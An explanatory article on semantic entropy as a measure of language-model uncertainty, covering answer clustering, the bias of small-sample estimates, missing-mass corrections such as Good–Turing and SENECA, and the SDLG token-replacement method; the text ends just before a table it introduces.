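# Searching for answers with different meanings to improve uncertainty estimates in language models

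## How differences in meaning are used to measure a model's uncertainty

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce false answers as fluently as true ones. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a score that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong, so that a user can check it or the system can decline to give it. One common approach asks the model the same question several times, groups the replies by meaning, and treats disagreement in meaning as uncertainty. A small number of replies can miss meanings to which the model assigns non-negligible probability, so some newer methods push the model toward meanings it has not yet produced.

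Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) extended it to newer models and longer answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, call semantic entropy "the foundational work" among methods that cluster answers. Their survey lists about 35 research methods that compare a model's outputs by meaning, but this count doesn't show how many products use one. Interest also extends beyond error detection. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, use a simple form of semantic entropy to weight votes among repeated answers to exam questions, and *Challenges of Implementing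 LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety gate for clinical work.

### From token probabilities to the probability of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. In ordinary sampling, which papers call multinomial sampling, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, without favouring new meanings. A setting called temperature makes those probabilities more or less even before the draw. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token.

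The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.12, even though each token was likely. Many researchers therefore use length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, so that the twenty-token answer counts as 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues use it but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. In experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, it made a considerable difference on CoQA, where questions about a supplied passage have answers of varying length, but none on TriviaQA, where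 trivia questions have very short answers.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of −p log p over all outcomes, so it is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The obvious way to measure a model's uncertainty would be to take the entropy over its possible answers, counting each exact string as one outcome.

Counting each wording as a separate answer can overstate a model's uncertainty, as a small example from Kuhn and colleagues shows. Asked for the capital of France, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, even though the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on the same city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris strings before computing the entropy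 gives 0.33, which reflects the model's uncertainty much better. The distortion grows with the number of ways to phrase an answer, so a model that is certain of a fact but has twenty natural ways to express it will look uncertain if every wording counts separately.

### Grouping answers by meaning

To add up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning, one needs a way to tell which answers do. Kuhn and colleagues use two-way entailment, which counts two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. They test this with an entailment model, a small model that labels the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They then use these labels to group the answers into clusters by meaning.

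1. The first answer opens a cluster of its own.
2. The procedure takes the next answer and pairs it with the first member of an existing cluster. It puts the question in front of both, because "Paris" alone asserts nothing, whereas "What is the capital of France? Paris" does.
3. The entailment model judges the pair in both directions.
4. If both verdicts are "entailment", the answer joins that cluster. If not, the procedure tries the next cluster.
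5. An answer that matches no cluster opens a new one, and the procedure returns to step 2 until no answers are left.

The procedure tests implication in both directions because a specific answer usually implies a vaguer one. "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but "1998" does not imply "1 October 1998", so a one-way test would put both answers in the same cluster. Whether they belong together depends on what the person asking wants to know, and Farquhar and colleagues report a case like this as a failure. When asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The procedure put these answers in two clusters and so rated the model as uncertain, even though its answers were consistent.

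Comparing each new answer only with a cluster's first member requires fewer comparisons, but because the entailment model's judgements are not perfectly consistent, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but found no noticeable problems from it in practice. When they labelled 300 cases by hand for each dataset, the model's judgements matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% of the time on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, however, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61%. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

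More recently, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) found that entailment models can fail to recognise when answers of very different lengths mean the same thing. On 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", the models gave an average similarity of only 0.29, when a good judge of equivalence should score close to 1. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs and are promoting their own replacement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary clustering fails. But such errors split one meaning into several clusters, which raises the entropy and makes a model that merely varies the length of its answers seem less sure than it is.

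### Semantic entropy and its two usual estimates

The probability of a meaning cluster c is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that belong to it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these cluster probabilities:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Computing the cluster probabilities exactly is infeasible because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Researchers instead estimate them from a sample, usually in one of two ways.

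The counted estimate uses the share of answers in each cluster as that cluster's probability. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works even with a commercial model whose owner does not reveal token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy.

The weighted estimate adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each cluster and divides by the total over all clusters, so the shares sum to one. It uses more information. If two answers each turn up once but the model gives one of them ten times the probability of the other, the weighted shares reflect that difference. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the two estimates performed about equally well.

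Take ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The numbers are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.

| Answer | Times drawn | Model's probability | Meaning cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.32 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.18 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.06 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.15 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.05 | Sydney |
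| Melbourne | 1 | 0.04 | Melbourne |

By counting, the three clusters have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The semantic entropy is then

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The same formula applied to the six separate wordings gives 1.70. With ten answers, the score ranges from 0, when all share one meaning, to log 10 (2.30), when each has a different meaning.

The weighted estimate counts each distinct wording once, however often it came up. The cluster totals are 0.56, 0.20 and 0.04, which sum to 0.80. Dividing by 0.80 gives shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.75. The remaining 0.20 of the model's probability belongs to strings that never came up in the ten draws. Some of them may be other ways to name the same three cities, and some may name a fourth, but neither estimate distinguishes between these cases.

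The original formula, from Kuhn and colleagues, instead averaged −log p(c) over the clusters they had found, giving each cluster equal weight. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) object that this average is valid only if clusters are drawn at random according to their own probabilities, whereas a language model samples strings. In the Paris example, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, equal weighting gives 1.20, but the true entropy is 0.33. The main estimator in the *Nature* paper weights each cluster by its share, as in the worked example.

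### Which part of the uncertainty this measures

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, the spread that remains within the predictions of a given model, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing which model is the right one. Aichberger and colleagues write this division out for meanings. Let p be the cluster probabilities under the model in use. Let q be the cluster probabilities under some other setting of the model's internal weights that the training data would also support. Then

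average of CE(p, q) = H(p) + average of KL(p, q)

where the averages run over all such alternative models, each weighted by how plausible the data make it. CE(p, q), the cross-entropy, is −Σ p(c) log q(c). KL(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)); it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The left side is the total uncertainty. H(p) is the aleatoric part, and it is precisely the semantic entropy. The average divergence is the epistemic part.

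The epistemic part of the uncertainty can be larger than the semantic entropy. Suppose the model in use gives one city a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, while half of the plausible alternative models give the same probabilities and the other half reverse them. The semantic entropy is only 0.20, but the average divergence, which measures the epistemic part, is 1.32, for a total of 1.52. Ten answers from the model in use would be nearly unanimous and would not reveal that an equally well-supported model favors the other city. Estimating the epistemic part requires averaging over plausible settings of billions of weights, which is so hard that most work on semantic entropy leaves it out.

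The word "aleatoric" can mislead here because in older usage it refers to chance in the world, such as the roll of a die. In the formula, it refers only to the spread in one model's answers, whatever the cause. A model's answers can vary even when the question has a fixed answer, such as the capital of Australia. Farquhar and colleagues do not divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, but they attribute the errors they detect to a model's lack of knowledge, which sounds epistemic. Liang and colleagues note that several researchers doubt that the classical division suits language models at all and have proposed others.

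### From a score to a detector

People commonly call false or unsupported output from a language model a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues focus on a narrower class, confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model might answer differently if sampled again. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Arbitrary answers vary in meaning from sample to sample, so their semantic entropy is high.

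A developer can use the uncertainty score to detect likely errors by picking a threshold and flagging every question that scores above it. The system can then refuse to answer, warn the user or look up the answer. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one.

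Suppose a model answers six questions and gets two wrong. The wrong answers have semantic entropies of 0.90 and 0.33, and the right ones have 0, 0, 0.50 and 0.64. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives eight pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with ties counting as half. The wrong answer at 0.90 is higher than all four right ones, and the one at 0.33 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't show how often an answer with an entropy of 0.90 is wrong.

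In the experiments, one answer to each question is labeled right or wrong, and the entropy is calculated from a separate set of sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly available model, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the clusters instead gave 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. The count was less useful on CoQA because it differed little between right and wrong answers, averaging 1.27 clusters when the model was right and 1.77 when it was wrong.

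Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, against 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. Sorting answers by meaning helps, but roughly one in five pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer is still ranked in the wrong order. Some of those pairs include an error that the model repeats every time, so its answers have a semantic entropy of zero.

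## Why ordinary sampling misses meanings

A semantic entropy of zero can mean that the model gives nearly all its probability to one meaning, or that ten sampled answers happened to share a meaning even though the model gives substantial probability to others. Ordinary sampling draws each answer independently, so getting the same meaning nine times doesn't make the tenth answer any more likely to differ.

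### The chance of missing a meaning

Suppose a meaning cluster has probability p under the model. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, the chance that all N of them miss it is

(1 − p)^N

The table shows this chance for ten draws alongside −p ln p, the cluster's contribution to the semantic entropy, in nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). The last column gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from the cluster.

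| Probability of the cluster | Chance that ten draws miss it | Contribution to entropy (nats) | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3% | 0.36 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 35% | 0.23 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.15 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.05 | 299 |

Ten draws nearly always find a meaning with probability 0.3. They usually miss one with probability 0.01, but it adds little to the entropy. The average loss is largest for meanings between these two. Multiplying the chance of missing a meaning by its contribution to the entropy gives an average loss of 0.01 nats at probability 0.3, 0.08 at 0.1, 0.09 at 0.05 and 0.04 at 0.01.

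The entropy estimate can fall by more than the missing term, because it assigns the missing share to the clusters that were sampled. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, its semantic entropy is 0.33. If ten draws all give Canberra, Canberra's estimated share rises to 1 and its own term also falls to zero, so the estimated entropy is zero.

Missed meanings can make errors harder to detect because they lower the uncertainty scores of only some questions. If all of a model's right answers came from questions where it was certain, and all its wrong answers from questions where it split its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two meanings, exact semantic entropy would separate right from wrong perfectly. With ten draws per question, 35% of the wrong answers would score zero and tie with the right ones, and the AUROC would drop from 1 to 0.83.

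Rare meanings can also add up. Take a second model that gives Canberra 0.9 and ten other cities 0.01 each. Ten draws all give Canberra just as often as before, 35% of the time, but the entropy they hide is now 0.56. The missing mass is the total probability of the meanings that no sample has shown. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, give its average over repeated samples of size n as

Σ p(1 − p)^n

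which is each cluster's probability times its chance of staying hidden. For the model with one alternative city this comes to 0.035, and for the model with ten it comes to 0.09. Splitting the same probability among more meanings hides more of it.

Ordinary sampling can miss even the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins its reply with "The" 95% of the time and then chooses among dozens of ways to finish the sentence, none with a probability above 0.04. The other 5% of the time, it writes "Sydney" and stops. "Sydney" is then the most probable string, but ten samples will all miss it about 60% of the time because its first token is unlikely. Aichberger and colleagues make this point against ordinary sampling, which in their view finds different meanings essentially by chance.

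### Why counted entropy comes out too low

The counted estimate uses sample shares as probabilities, and statisticians have known since the 1950s that such estimates are too low on average.

The entropy estimate is low partly because it sums only over the clusters that were sampled. It would be low even if no clusters were missing, because entropy is highest when the shares are equal and a small sample is usually more lopsided than the distribution behind it. Suppose there are two meanings with probability 0.5 each, so the true entropy is 0.69. Two draws have the same meaning half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and different meanings half the time, which gives 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. Ten draws almost never miss either meaning, but they often split six to four or seven to three, so the average estimate is 0.64.

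A model that spreads its probability evenly over fifty meanings has an entropy of 3.91, but a score from ten answers cannot exceed 2.30.

The bias makes scores too low on average, but a single score can still be too high. For the model that gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, the average score from ten draws is 0.27, against a true value of 0.33. If Sydney turns up in three of the ten draws, the score is 0.61. A user who asks a question once gets only one score, which is affected by both the bias and random noise.

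Drawing more answers reduces both. Going from 10 draws to 100 lowers the chance of missing a cluster of probability 0.05 from 60% to 0.6%. But the model must then write ten times as many answers, and the entailment model has more answers to sort, so most studies of semantic entropy use about ten draws.

### How large the underestimate is in practice

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on five openly available instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used four question sets. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 contain general questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical ones with up to 15 reference answers each. The researchers built the fourth, POTATO, from 131 questions with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth".

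The team could not compute the exact semantic entropy, so they used the weighted estimate from 100 samples as a reference. They then divided the counted estimates from 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 samples by this reference. At the usual small sample sizes, the average ratio was below 1, which is the underestimate that theory predicts.

With ten samples, the mean squared error was only 0.09 for Gemma-3-12B on HotpotQA, but it ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the five models on BioASQ. The square roots of the BioASQ figures give a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this literature, that error is more than half of the range that ten answers can cover.

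The reference is an estimate that tends to be too low, so the true shortfall is probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest. The team defends the reference by showing that, well before the hundredth sample, each further batch of ten adds little information. They also excluded questions on which the reference was zero, because the ratio would be undefined. The ratios therefore cover only questions on which the model gave answers with at least two meanings in 100 tries.

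Access to token probabilities did not help much. The weighted estimate uses them, but it showed the same underestimate as the counted one. McCabe and colleagues found that the two methods produce nearly identical cluster shares on average. Token probabilities can correct the weight of a sampled answer, but they give no information about how the remaining probability divides among unsampled answers.

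The team treated the cluster labels as correct, but clustering can wrongly split one meaning into several, as Hoche and colleagues found. Missing meanings can make a score from ten samples too low, while these false extra meanings can make it too high, and the two errors may not cancel out on a given question.

### Estimating the missing mass from the sample

Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects and want to know how many species they have not caught. Their standard tool, the Good–Turing estimate, takes its name from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses only the number of clusters that turned up exactly once:

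estimated missing mass = (clusters seen exactly once) / n

The meaning of any one of the ten answers is new compared with the other nine exactly when its cluster contains no other answer. The fraction of answers that are alone in their clusters therefore estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that one more draw brings a new meaning. Strictly, it estimates the missing mass for a sample of nine answers, which causes a small bias.

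The noise is a bigger problem. McCabe and Huang cite a lower bound of about 0.6/n on the worst-case mean squared error, where n is the number of sampled answers. With ten answers, the typical error in the worst case is at least roughly 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example, ten answers about the capital of Australia gave Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. One cluster turned up once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.1. The ecological statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published a formula in 2003 that uses this figure to correct the entropy. Write C for one minus the estimated missing mass and s for a cluster's share of the sample. The corrected entropy is

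H = −Σ Cs log(Cs) / (1 − (1 − Cs)^n)

The formula makes two adjustments:

1. It multiplies every share by C, which sets aside room for unseen meanings. The shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.
2. It divides each cluster's term by the chance that ten draws would find such a cluster at all. For a cluster of probability 0.09 that chance is 61%, so each one that turns up has to stand for about 1.6 clusters of its kind.

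The three terms are then 0.33, 0.37 and 0.35, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06. No new answers were needed.

If all ten answers have different meanings, the estimated missing mass is 1 and the formula is undefined. If no cluster contains exactly one answer, the correction leaves the shares unchanged.

McCabe and colleagues designed a hybrid to address these problems by combining the Good–Turing estimate with a graded count of meanings. For the graded count, an entailment model gives each pair of answers a probability of entailment rather than a yes or no. These probabilities form a network, and a sum over the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix gives the number of clusters, which need not be whole. With ten answers, the count ranges from 1 when all fully agree to 10 when no two agree. The hybrid uses the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and the graded count, unless all answers differ,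 in which case it uses the graded count. The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the five models, with ten samples per question.

| Question set | Counted estimate | Good–Turing correction | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

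The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every question set. On BioASQ it cut the error by more than half, though the typical error was still 0.8 to 0.9. Its estimates were far too high on three POTATO questions, where a very rare meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers and inflated the formula's estimate of how many more meanings there were.

### A self-consistent estimate

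SENECA, which McCabe and Huang designed for small samples, takes a different route to the missing mass. It starts from the formula for the average missing mass and looks for a value that agrees with itself. Let m be a guess at the missing mass and ν an estimate of the number of unseen clusters, obtained separately. SENECA shrinks the shares of the observed clusters to make room for m, divides m equally among the unseen clusters, and computes the average missing mass that such a distribution would produce. The estimate is the m for which the result equals the guess:

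m = Σ (1 − m)s · (1 − (1 − m)s)^n + m · (1 − m/ν)^n

The sum covers the observed clusters, and the last term covers the unseen ones. In the Australian example with one unseen city, the two sides are equal when m is about 0.08. Using this value instead of 0.1 in the Chao–Shen formula gives an entropy of 1.05, almost the same as before.

The researchers tested SENECA on 72 artificial distributions, where the true entropy is known, with ten samples per trial and a thousand trials each. With more clusters than samples, the counted estimate had a typical error of between 0.81 and 1.39, depending on the shape of the distribution. SENECA's was between 0.49 and 0.60, the lowest of the eight estimators for every shape. With ten clusters or fewer, its advantage over the counted estimate was much smaller, and the James–Stein estimator, an older small-sample method, sometimes did better.

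Much of this gain disappeared when the task was to find wrong answers. McCabe and Huang drew ten answers per question from five models on six question sets and compared the methods by AUROC. In the combined results, SENECA and four other improved entropy estimators scored above ordinary semantic entropy, but their scores differed from each other by at most about 0.00055. A variant of SENECA that uses the graded count came third overall, behind the graded count itself and the hybrid entropy.

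The earlier study by McCabe and colleagues also suggests that better error detection comes mostly from grading the similarity between the answers that were sampled, and much less from allowing for those that were not. When they ranked eleven scores by how well they detect errors, the pure Good–Turing correction was in the bottom group with uncorrected semantic entropy. The graded count was in the top group, and the hybrid entropy came a little below it. A correction that raises most scores together can make them far more accurate while hardly changing their order, and AUROC measures only that order.

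### When all ten answers agree

The correction is least useful where a missed meaning does the most harm. Suppose all ten sampled answers are Canberra. They form one cluster of ten, so no cluster appeared exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. The Chao–Shen formula then leaves Canberra's share at 1 and returns an entropy of zero. SENECA does no better. McCabe and Huang prove that when the sample contains a single cluster and ν lies within the limits they set, the only self-consistent value of m is zero, and their algorithm assigns it directly.

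Other meanings can still have substantial probability when ten sampled answers agree and the estimated missing mass is zero. If their total probability is 0.26, the model will still produce ten agreeing answers about 5% of the time. If all of that 0.26 belonged to one other meaning, the true semantic entropy would be 0.57.

For the model that gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, the estimate is close to right on average but often wrong for a single sample. In 39% of samples, Sydney appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.1 even though both meanings have appeared. In another 35%, Sydney never appears, so the estimate is zero even though the true missing mass is 0.1. Averaged over many samples, the estimate is 0.039 and the truth is 0.035, but a user deciding whether to trust one answer has only one sample.

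The hybrid can return a score slightly above zero here, because the graded count exceeds 1 whenever the entailment model assigns a probability below 1 to two answers matching. The excess reflects differences between ten answers that all name Canberra, so it provides no evidence about Sydney. Finding out whether the language model gives Sydney non-negligible probability requires getting it to write "Sydney", or at least computing how likely it was to do so.

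### Why temperature, nucleus sampling and diverse beam search do not target meaning

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied and can uncover meanings that ordinary sampling misses. At temperature T, the software raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the choice between Canberra and Sydney depends on a single token, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 0.81 and 0.19. The chance that ten draws all miss Sydney then falls from 35% to 12%.

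Raising the temperature flattens every choice the model makes, including the choice between two wordings of the same answer, such as "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". It also raises the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Suppose the model gives Canberra 0.9, Sydney 0.09, and spreads the last 0.01 evenly over 50,000 tokens that make no sense at that point. At a temperature of 1.5, those 50,000 tokens together have 60% of the probability. Real models do not spread their leftover probability this evenly, but the example shows how answers can turn into the nonsense that Kuhn and colleagues saw at the same temperature.

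Raising the temperature also changes the quantity being measured. If two meanings have shares of 0.81 and 0.19 at the higher temperature, the semantic entropy is 0.48, while the model's own semantic entropy is 0.33. Counting clusters among high-temperature answers estimates the 0.48, so anyone who wants the model's own entropy has to correct for the difference.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) attributes the repetition to drawing each answer independently. Raising the temperature broadens the choice of each next token, but it does not make one answer depend on another, so two answers can still land in the same likely region. The paper also distinguishes this token-by-token temperature from one applied to the probabilities of whole answers. Whole-answer temperature tends to keep the text coherent, but sampling from it exactly is infeasible, and token-by-token temperature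 is generally a poor approximation to it.

Nucleus sampling makes rare meanings harder to find. At each step, the software keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, often 0.9, and discards the rest. This removes unlikely nonsense, but it can also remove a meaning completely. If one token has probability 0.92 and leads to Canberra, and another has 0.08 and leads to Sydney, a level of 0.9 keeps only the first, and no number of draws will produce Sydney. McCabe and Huang used this setting in their tests on language models, following Farquhar and colleagues, so their corrections could at best recover the meanings that remained.

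Beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step, which tends to yield near-copies of one sentence. Diverse beam search divides the partial answers into groups and penalises tokens that earlier groups chose at the same position. An answer can avoid this penalty by changing the wording but not the meaning. If an earlier group produced "It's Canberra", then "The capital is Canberra" avoids the penalty, while "It's Sydney" is penalised for repeating "It's" even though its meaning is different. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes such methods as fast heuristics without a coherent notion of what makes two texts similar, and it cites earlier reports that they can cause incoherence and sudden changes of topic. Neither form of beam search draws answers at random, so the frequencies of the answers do not estimate the model's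 probabilities.

### Whether post-training leaves fewer meanings to find

Developers first train a language model to continue large amounts of text, producing a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that people prefer. Several studies from 2026 find that post-training makes a model's outputs less varied.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, which have the same architecture and initial training data. The researchers asked each model for stories beginning "Once upon a time", labelled the stories by content, and computed the semantic entropy of the labels. The instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower than the base models, and in most comparisons larger instruction-tuned models were less varied than smaller ones. A story prompt has no correct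 answer, so this result does not show how much post-training reduces variety in answers to factual questions.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three separate lines of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every training stage. It finds that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights and is not caused by writing out reasoning before the answer, as some versions do. If that holds more widely, changing the format of the answer will not restore the lost variety.

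The most direct evidence for factual questions comes from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 40% of the questions when grouped by overlapping word pairs, and on 79% when grouped by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The result therefore depends heavily on the clustering method. Word overlap tends to separate paraphrases, and embeddings can merge answers that contradict each other.

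The comparison between base and post-trained models avoids part of this problem because Liu applied the same clustering method to both. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the post-trained one. The share was far lower in other model families, at 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a model from the Tulu 3 project. On this evidence, post-training can make unanimous answers common, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the training recipe.

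Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the share of single-cluster questions only from 40% to 38%. Liu concludes that the narrowing comes from the distribution the model has learned, not from the sampling procedure.

If Liu is right, many unanimous samples miss almost nothing. When a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.05, ten draws often miss it, so the estimated entropy is too low and a method that finds Sydney can correct the score. When post-training has pushed that probability down to 0.001, the true semantic entropy is below 0.01, so finding Sydney would barely change the score.

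## Replacing a token to change the meaning

Ten ordinary samples are more likely to miss a meaning that has probability 0.05 than to find it. Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG) searches for such meanings by taking the model's first answer, replacing one token with another that would probably change the meaning, and having the model write the rest. If the first answer is "The capital is Canberra", SDLG might replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" and have the model continue from there.

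Lukas Aichberger, Kajetan Schweighofer, Mykyta Ielanskyi and Sepp Hochreiter developed the method at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria. Aichberger et al. (2024) presented a first version in the workshop paper *How Many Opinions Does Your LLM Have?*. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) then presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*.

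The procedure runs as follows:

1. The language model answers the question.
2. An entailment model compares this first answer with itself, and a calculation on the result shows which tokens matter most to the meaning.
3. The software scores every pair made up of a token in the first answer and a possible replacement, and ranks the pairs.
4. It takes the highest-ranked pair, keeps the text before the chosen token, inserts the replacement and discards everything after it.
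5. The language model continues from the replacement until it produces an end marker.
6. The software goes back to the first answer and repeats steps 4 and 5 with the next pair, until it has enough answers.

### Finding the token that carries the meaning

An entailment model normally compares two different answers. SDLG gives it the same answer twice. Any statement implies itself, so the entailment model assigns a high probability to "entailment" and almost none to "contradiction". SDLG then computes a loss, a number that measures how far the verdict is from a chosen target. The target here is the wrong verdict, "contradiction":

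L = −log P(contradiction)

The loss is 6.9 if the entailment model assigns contradiction a probability of 0.001, and 0.69 if it assigns a probability of 0.5. Lowering the loss therefore means changing the answer until it contradicts the original.

The entailment model represents each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. A token's gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each of these numbers. If the gradient is large for "Einstein" and small for "did", a slight change to the embedding of "Einstein" would move the prediction toward contradiction much more than the same change to the embedding of "did".

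One gradient calculation covers every token in the answer. Testing each replacement with the entailment model instead would take half a million runs for a ten-token answer and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so SDLG uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. After the language model has finished the new answers, the entailment model compares them in the usual way and sorts them into meaning clusters.

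### The three scores

Let z be the embedding of a token in the first answer, g its gradient, and z′ the embedding of a possible replacement.

The attribution score measures how much a token contributes to the meaning, and so which token to replace:

A = ‖z ⊙ g‖

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the embedding is multiplied by its own slope, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector (the square root of the sum of its squares). Each product roughly estimates how much the loss would change if that number were set to zero. A number already close to zero therefore adds little to the length, even if its slope is steep. Aichberger and colleagues note that other measures of a token's contribution could replace this one.

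The substitution score measures whether a particular replacement would shift the meaning:

S = (z − z′) · g / (‖z − z′‖ ‖g‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between z − z′ and the gradient of the loss. The gradient points toward a higher loss, so moving against it lowers the loss. If z′ lies in that direction from z, the score is close to 1. A score of 0 means that the replacement moves the embedding perpendicular to the gradient, with no first-order effect on the verdict, and a negative score means that it moves the embedding toward a higher loss.

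In an invented example where each embedding has two numbers, "Einstein" has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying these element by element gives (1.2, 0.8), and the length of that vector, 1.44, is the token's attribution score. "Did" has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (0.1, 0), which give a score of 0.1, so "Einstein" is the better token to replace. If "Schweitzer" has the embedding (1, 0), subtracting it from that of "Einstein" gives (1, 1). This points in almost the same direction as the gradient for "Einstein", so the substitution score is 0.99. A variant spelling of "Einstein" at (2.8, 0.4) would give a difference of (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the gradient, so its substitution score would be 0.

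Both of these scores come from the entailment model, which has no information about whether the replacement fits the question. The importance score supplies this. It is the probability that the language model gives to the replacement at that position:

I = p(replacement | question, tokens before it)

Without this score, SDLG could substitute a word that makes no sense in context, and the rest of the answer might become incoherent. An answer that the model would almost never generate also adds almost nothing to semantic entropy, even if its meaning is very different.

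### How the scores combine

Aichberger and colleagues rank the pairs by the plain average of the three scores. They report that changing the weights has little effect on the results, so SDLG doesn't need the kind of tuning that temperature does.

The table gives invented scores for the first answer "Albert Einstein did", with all three on a scale from 0 to 1.

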